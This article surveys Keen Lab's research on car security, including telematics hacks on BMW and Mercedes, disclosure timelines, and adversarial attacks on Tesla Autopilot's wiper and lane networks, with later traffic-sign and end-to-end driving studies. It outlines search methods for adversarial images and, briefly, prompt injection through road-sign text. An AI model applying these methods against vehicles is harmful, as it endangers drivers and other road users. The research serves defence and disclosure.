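The lab also tried the text-message attack on Mercedes's telematics unit. It got the unit to join a fake GSM station and worked out the message format, but Mercedes signed each command with a private key that was not in the car. The attack had worked on BMW cars because their telematics unit contained the keys needed to forge a command.

The researchers found no way into the telematics unit's Linux system, so they obtained a development version with a debugging interface already open. From there they took over the chip that sends CAN messages and used it to send messages of their choice. They also showed that the chip's software could be downgraded to an older, vulnerable version. They did not demonstrate an attack on a production car, which would first require a way into the Linux system.

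The lab also looked at the airbag controller, which shares a CAN bus with the head unit. On the bench, with a light bulb in place of the airbag, the researchers tried to replace the controller's software, change its settings and use a standard procedure for setting off airbags in scrapped cars. All three attempts failed. Publishing these failures was useful, but a few weeks of unsuccessful work by people new to airbags is only weak evidence that the controller is secure.

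### Kaspersky's later work on MBUX

In January 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky published another study of first-generation MBUX on its research site, Securelist. Its researchers called Keen Lab's report a good starting point, reused its method of connecting to the head unit's internal network, and focused on areas the report had covered less, such as USB and diagnostics. Their work led to 13 more CVEs.

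Their attacks on a real car, a Mercedes B180, required access to a USB port. Drivers can save a profile with their seat position and favourite radio stations to a USB stick and reload it later. The head unit did not check these files thoroughly enough. One flaw let an attacker write files to locations they chose, and another could crash the route-prediction service each time it started. The researchers also found that the head unit still did not check whether someone had altered the files on its disk.

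Mercedes had known about the flaws since August 2022, according to Candid.Technology's *Experts find security flaws in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems*, so the public waited more than two years for the details. For the flaws Keen Lab found, the wait was less than five months.

### When should the public learn the details?

| Research | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed | Full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
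| Tesla, first attack | September 2016 | By 18 September 2016 | 18 September 2016 | July 2017 |
| Tesla, second attack | June 2017 | By July 2017 | July 2017 | August 2018 |
| BMW | 25 February 2018 | 9 March 2018 | Remote flaws, April to August 2018 | 8 August 2019 |
| Lexus | By March 2020 | By March 2020 | New cars by March 2020; update offered for older ones | Apparently never |
| Mercedes-Benz | 24 December 2020 | 15 January 2021 | Some fixes already under way; others from 30 January 2021 | May 2021 |

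There is a strong case for delaying publication of the BMW text-message attack, because publishing early would have helped attackers much more than drivers. An attacker needed the message format and the keys, which the lab had worked hard to recover, and owners could have done little to protect themselves before BMW changed the settings.

The case for delay is weaker for the Lexus. BlueBorne was already public, so a capable attacker knew where to look, and an owner who knew of the risk could perhaps have turned Bluetooth off. A short early warning without the technical details would have done little harm. Delay also becomes harder to justify once a fix is available. Kaspersky's researchers could build on the Mercedes report, but nobody outside Toyota and Keen Lab can examine the Lexus attack in the same way.

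#### Awards and independence

BMW gave the lab its research award on 22 May 2018, the day the summary came out. According to Urban, BMW and the lab were also discussing joint research on Android systems and automated driving, as well as consulting on over-the-air updates. Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, sent a signed letter of thanks, and its head of car IT security told SecurityWeek that he hoped to continue the collaboration.

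Such thanks are much better than lawsuits, and they encourage researchers to report what they find. But a lab that hopes to work for a carmaker has a reason to criticise it gently, and the BMW publications show some signs of this. In 2018, the lab wrote that skilled attackers could use its methods "at a very low cost", and that answering diagnostic messages at driving speed could cause "serious security issues". The 2019 paper, to which BMW contributed, omits the remark about cost and shortens the second phrase to "issues". It also changes the attack's range from "wide-range" to "mid-range", although both versions give the same estimate of hundreds of metres.

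Some of these changes may simply improve accuracy, and the later paper contains far more technical evidence. Unpublished research is a larger concern, because outsiders can't tell whether a lab found nothing or agreed to keep quiet.

#### New rules in 2021

China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. Companies that supply such products in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab can therefore still report flaws to BMW or Toyota, but it cannot privately warn a foreign government agency or research group. If the rules had applied to BMW's flaws in 2018, the ministry could have known about them for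 around five months before BMW finished its remote fixes.

Keen Lab published the last car report on its English blog less than four months before the rules took effect. The rules may have discouraged further publications, but the timing alone is not much evidence of that.

UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, requires a maker seeking approval for a new type of car to show that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout the car's life. This includes watching for new flaws and responding to them within a reasonable time. The European Union has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for repairs and does not require makers to tell the public what they have repaired.

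## How did hacking Teslas lead to attacks on what Autopilot sees?

Keen Lab's 2017 attack gave it root access to a Tesla's Autopilot computer. For its next project, the lab had the same access on a Model S 75 running newer software, version 2018.6.1, and used it to study how the car interprets camera images. It published the results in March 2019.

Autopilot recognizes lanes, other cars and rain with neural networks, which are programs that learn such tasks from many examples. Root access let the researchers replace an image with their own just before it entered a network, then read the network's output. They could test one altered image after another on Tesla's own software, which outsiders cannot normally examine.

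The finished attacks on the wipers and lane recognition did not require hacking into the car, because they reached its neural networks through the cameras, using a television or stickers on the road. An attacker could design such an attack on their own car and then use it against other cars with the same software, but the lab tried this on only one car.

### Steering with a gamepad

The lab also used its root access more directly, to steer the car. When Autopilot is steering, its computer sends a target steering angle to the power steering ECU. A small chip on the computer's board passes these messages to the chassis CAN bus.

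Tesla had made the messages hard to forge. Each one carries a running count, and a second, private CAN bus provides a further safeguard. The lab therefore altered the program that prepares the genuine messages rather than adding its own. The altered messages went out with the correct count and the lab's steering angle.

The researchers connected a gamepad to a mobile device by Bluetooth. The hijacked Autopilot computer fetched commands from the device over 3G or Wi-Fi and sent back the current steering angle. How much control this gave depended on the driving mode:

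| Driving mode | Control over the steering |
|---|---|
| Parked | No limits |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | At around 8 km/h, apparently because the computer took the car to be parking itself |
| Adaptive cruise control on, at high speed | No limits |
| Adaptive cruise control off | Possible "by one chance", a phrase the lab did not explain |

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed or a safe distance from the one ahead, so drivers use it mostly on fast roads. This makes the third row of the table the most alarming. However, an attacker would first have to break into the car and then stay connected to it. The Register's *FYI* (2019) pointed out that the person with the gamepad sat in the front seat during the demonstration.

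### Turning on the wipers in dry weather

Many cars detect rain with an optical sensor, which measures how much light the windscreen reflects. Tesla instead photographed the windscreen with a fisheye camera that had a 120-degree view. A small neural network turned the picture into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the glass was to be wet. If the score was high enough, the Autopilot computer started the wipers.

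The lab wanted to raise this score on a dry day with an adversarial example, an input altered so that a neural network misreads it. In a well-known case from 2014, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but the network now labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

Researchers usually make an adversarial example by calculating how each pixel affects the network's output and adjusting the pixels accordingly. This requires access to the network's internal workings, and Tesla's network was in a compiled form that the lab could not take apart. The lab could only submit an image and read the score, which took at least a second each time. A camera image has about 1.2 million pixels, so testing them one by one would have taken two weeks for each round of adjustments.

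They turned to particle swarm optimization, a search method that needs only the scores. It worked as follows:

1. The program made 50 random noise patterns, each the size of the camera image, with a limit on how much any pixel could change.
2. It added each pattern to the original image and had the car score the result.
3. It shifted each pattern towards a mix of two others: the best version of that pattern so far, and the best that any of the 50 had reached.
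4. It repeated the scoring and shifting until the best score stopped rising.

One search raised an image's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, above the 0.25 that the lab gave as an example of a threshold for success. The altered image looked almost identical to the original, but when the researchers fed it to the Autopilot computer, the wipers started working very fast.

#### From pixels to a television

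This attack still relied on root access, because nobody outside a car can change every pixel its camera records. When the researchers confined the noise to a small patch, the score fell but stayed above the threshold. However, they could not reproduce the patch's exact shape and brightness in front of a real camera.

They then put a television in front of the car and searched for a picture to show on it. The television displayed a picture, the fisheye camera recorded it, the car scored it, and the program used the score to choose the next picture. Every picture therefore had to work despite the lens's distortion and the screen's limits.

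Random black and white dots hardly raised the score. The lab suspected that the camera's resolution was too low to capture them, and the fisheye lens also made the television look small. Worley noise, a computer-generated texture of irregular cells that graphics artists use to imitate water or stone, worked much better. The camera could capture its larger shapes, and the researchers thought the network might be responding mainly to texture. They gave no score for the television test but wrote that the picture had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

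The television picture was cruder than the altered camera image, because a passer-by would almost certainly have noticed a television showing a strange pattern in front of a car, but would not have noticed the digital noise.

### Hiding a lane and inventing one

Lane recognition matters more, because Autopilot uses it to steer. In the 2018 software, one large network handled most of the driving-related vision tasks. One of its outputs was a 640 by 416 grid, where the value at each point measured how strongly the image indicated a lane line there. Other code joined the points into lines, removed likely errors and built a map of the surroundings, which a controller used to steer.

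The lab first tried to hide a real lane line from Autopilot. Strong digital noise on the left-hand line erased it from the output, but weaker noise changed almost nothing. On a real road, patches around the line removed it from the car's central display. Even the smallest version that worked was conspicuous enough that the researchers expected a driver to notice it. They concluded that the lane recognition had "good robustness" and guessed that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

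They then tried the opposite by painting three tiny squares into a camera image, and the network detected a lane line with high confidence. Next, they put small stickers on the road at an intersection and approached with Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-keeping function, switched on. The car followed the stickers to the left. Beyond the intersection, Autopilot treated the line in the middle of the road as the right-hand edge of its lane, so the car continued in the oncoming lane.

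A useful lane detector has to accept weak evidence because real lane lines are often worn, dirty or interrupted. If it needs very little evidence, an attacker has to cover nearly all of a line to hide it but needs only a few marks to create one, which fits these results. A stricter detector would prevent some false lines but miss more real ones. A better solution is to use other information too. The lab pointed out that the car could have ignored the false lane if it had detected that the lane led into oncoming traffic.

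The intersection also mattered because it had no real lines to compete with the stickers. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a paper by another team, supports this. The team drew straight white lines on roads that already had lane markings and tested them on a production lane-centring system. The attack succeeded 2.5% of the time with 12 metres of added line and 53.75% of the time with 36 metres.

The Keen Lab paper does not report how many times the researchers drove through the intersection or how often the car went the wrong way. They used one car with one software version, at a place they had chosen and prepared. Their test therefore shows that the error could happen, but not how often the stickers would work elsewhere.

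### The peer-reviewed study

Members of the lab developed the lane attack further with researchers from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Pennsylvania State University. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) blamed the "over-sensitivity" of Tesla's lane detection and set out to find the least noticeable marking that would trigger the detection. They used the same car model and software version as in 2019.

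Their program described each marking by physical measurements, such as its length, width and distance from the car, so that they could copy the result onto a road. It rated a marking x with the formula

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x)

where V_lane is the total strength of the false line in the network's output, and V_perturb is the total brightness the marking adds to the camera image. A high score means a strong false line from a faint marking. The team compared five search methods, and particle swarm optimization again did best.

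The program found an effective marking in each of five scenes, but the scores ranged from 579 on clean, bright ground to 108 on dirty ground. Long, narrow markings worked best. On a real road, Jing and colleagues used a white sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 metres long, and the network detected a false line in both bright and dark conditions. A sticker at an angle to the car's path produced a weaker line than a straight sticker did.

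They also repeated the intersection test. With Autosteer on and an average speed above 40 km/h, the car moved 5.1 metres to the side and continued in the oncoming lane. This paper has far more measurements than the first, but almost all are of the network's output. It again doesn't report how many times they tried to send the car into the wrong lane or how often they succeeded.

### How well do Tesla's replies hold up?

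Tencent Keen Security Lab printed a reply from Tesla to each of the three 2019 experiments.

Tesla objected that the wiper attack relied on a television placed directly in front of the windscreen, which drivers would not encounter in real life. It also said that the automatic setting was a beta feature and that drivers could operate the wipers by hand. These objections are mostly fair. The lab suggested that an attacker could use a roadside screen, or the advertising displays that many Chinese taxis carry in their rear windows, but it did not demonstrate either, and unwanted wiping is more of a nuisance than a danger.

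Tesla said it had fixed the "primary vulnerability" with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported this research. But the lab used a gamepad to steer a car running 2018 software, so the 2017 update can't have closed every way in. The 2018 update may have done so. Tesla's reply addressed only the break-in, not why a hijacked Autopilot computer could turn the wheel when the driver had not switched Autopilot on.

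Tesla called the sticker attack on lane detection "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. It also stressed that the researchers had altered the road. But misleading marks also occur without an attacker. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how road repairs, guard rails and the shadows of wires can resemble lane lines.

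The driver can prevent an accident only if there is enough time to react. Jing and colleagues calculated that the car needed only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres off course, while drivers take 1.2 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. The 0.918-second figure can't be right, because the car would have to accelerate sideways at about 12 m/s², which is more than the grip of ordinary tyres allows.

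At 3 m/s², still a firm swerve, the move would take about 1.8 seconds. But the car would be 2.7 metres off course after 1.35 seconds, which could put much of it in the wrong lane before a typical driver reacted. The researchers' worry is reasonable even though their figure is wrong. An alert driver with both hands on the wheel might do better, but neither paper tested this. Attack studies have largely overlooked both driver intervention and emergency braking, according to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025).

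Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly called the 2019 research "solid work". The Register could not find out whether Tesla had changed the lane or wiper software. When Jing and colleagues later sent Tesla their findings, the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention, but it did not mention any plan for a fix.

### Do such attacks work on other production cars?

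Most later road tests on production cars have targeted traffic-sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models, using stickers from earlier academic attacks. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. The team chose the four models from five brands, including Tesla, but did not say which it left out.

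Part of the explanation seems to be that these cars remember a sign until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the camera at every moment when the car might detect it, while one who wants to fake a sign needs to succeed only once. If a car gets ten independent chances to detect a sign, a sticker that hides a real sign 90% of the time would keep it hidden through all ten only 35% of the time. Over the same ten chances, a fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time would succeed at least once in 65% of cases.

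As with Tesla's lanes, making a car detect a sign that isn't there is easier than hiding a real one, though for a different reason. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that cars detect as traffic signs. The pictures worked 97% of the time on production cars from two leading brands.

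### What has changed in Tesla's system?

Tesla has since replaced the design that Keen Lab studied. In 2018, neural networks recognized objects and lanes, and separate code decided how to steer. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, uses a single network to turn camera images into control commands for the car. Tesla trained it on driving data from its customers' cars. Versions 13 and 14 kept this approach and added features such as processing sound from around the car. Private owners still have to supervise the system.

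Keen Lab's sticker attack worked on the older system because its controller steered by a map of lane lines. In an end-to-end system, a false line has to change the driving decision itself, and the network can also use everything else in view, including oncoming cars, to make that decision. This could make the system harder to fool with a few stickers. It also makes errors harder to trace, because there may be no separate lane output to inspect. There seems to be no published test of Keen Lab's stickers on the new system.

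Its record in ordinary driving is mixed. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a Tesla passed all ten test-track trials at about 20 mph (32 km/h), each involving a left-turning vehicle or a pedestrian crossing the road. But in October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted story from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

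Researchers have attacked other end-to-end systems, mostly in simulation. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches on several driving models. On one recorded drive, the patches raised the collision rate of two models from 16.7% to 33.3%, but none of the models drove the wrong way or left the road. Some newer driving models can also read, and Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, pointed to a study in which misleading text on signs acted as instructions to such models.

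*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack similar to Keen Lab's idea of using a screen on the back of a taxi. A car with a display on its rear drives ahead of the victim, tracks how the victim responds and changes the picture to steer it along a different route. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The physical tests used a small model car.
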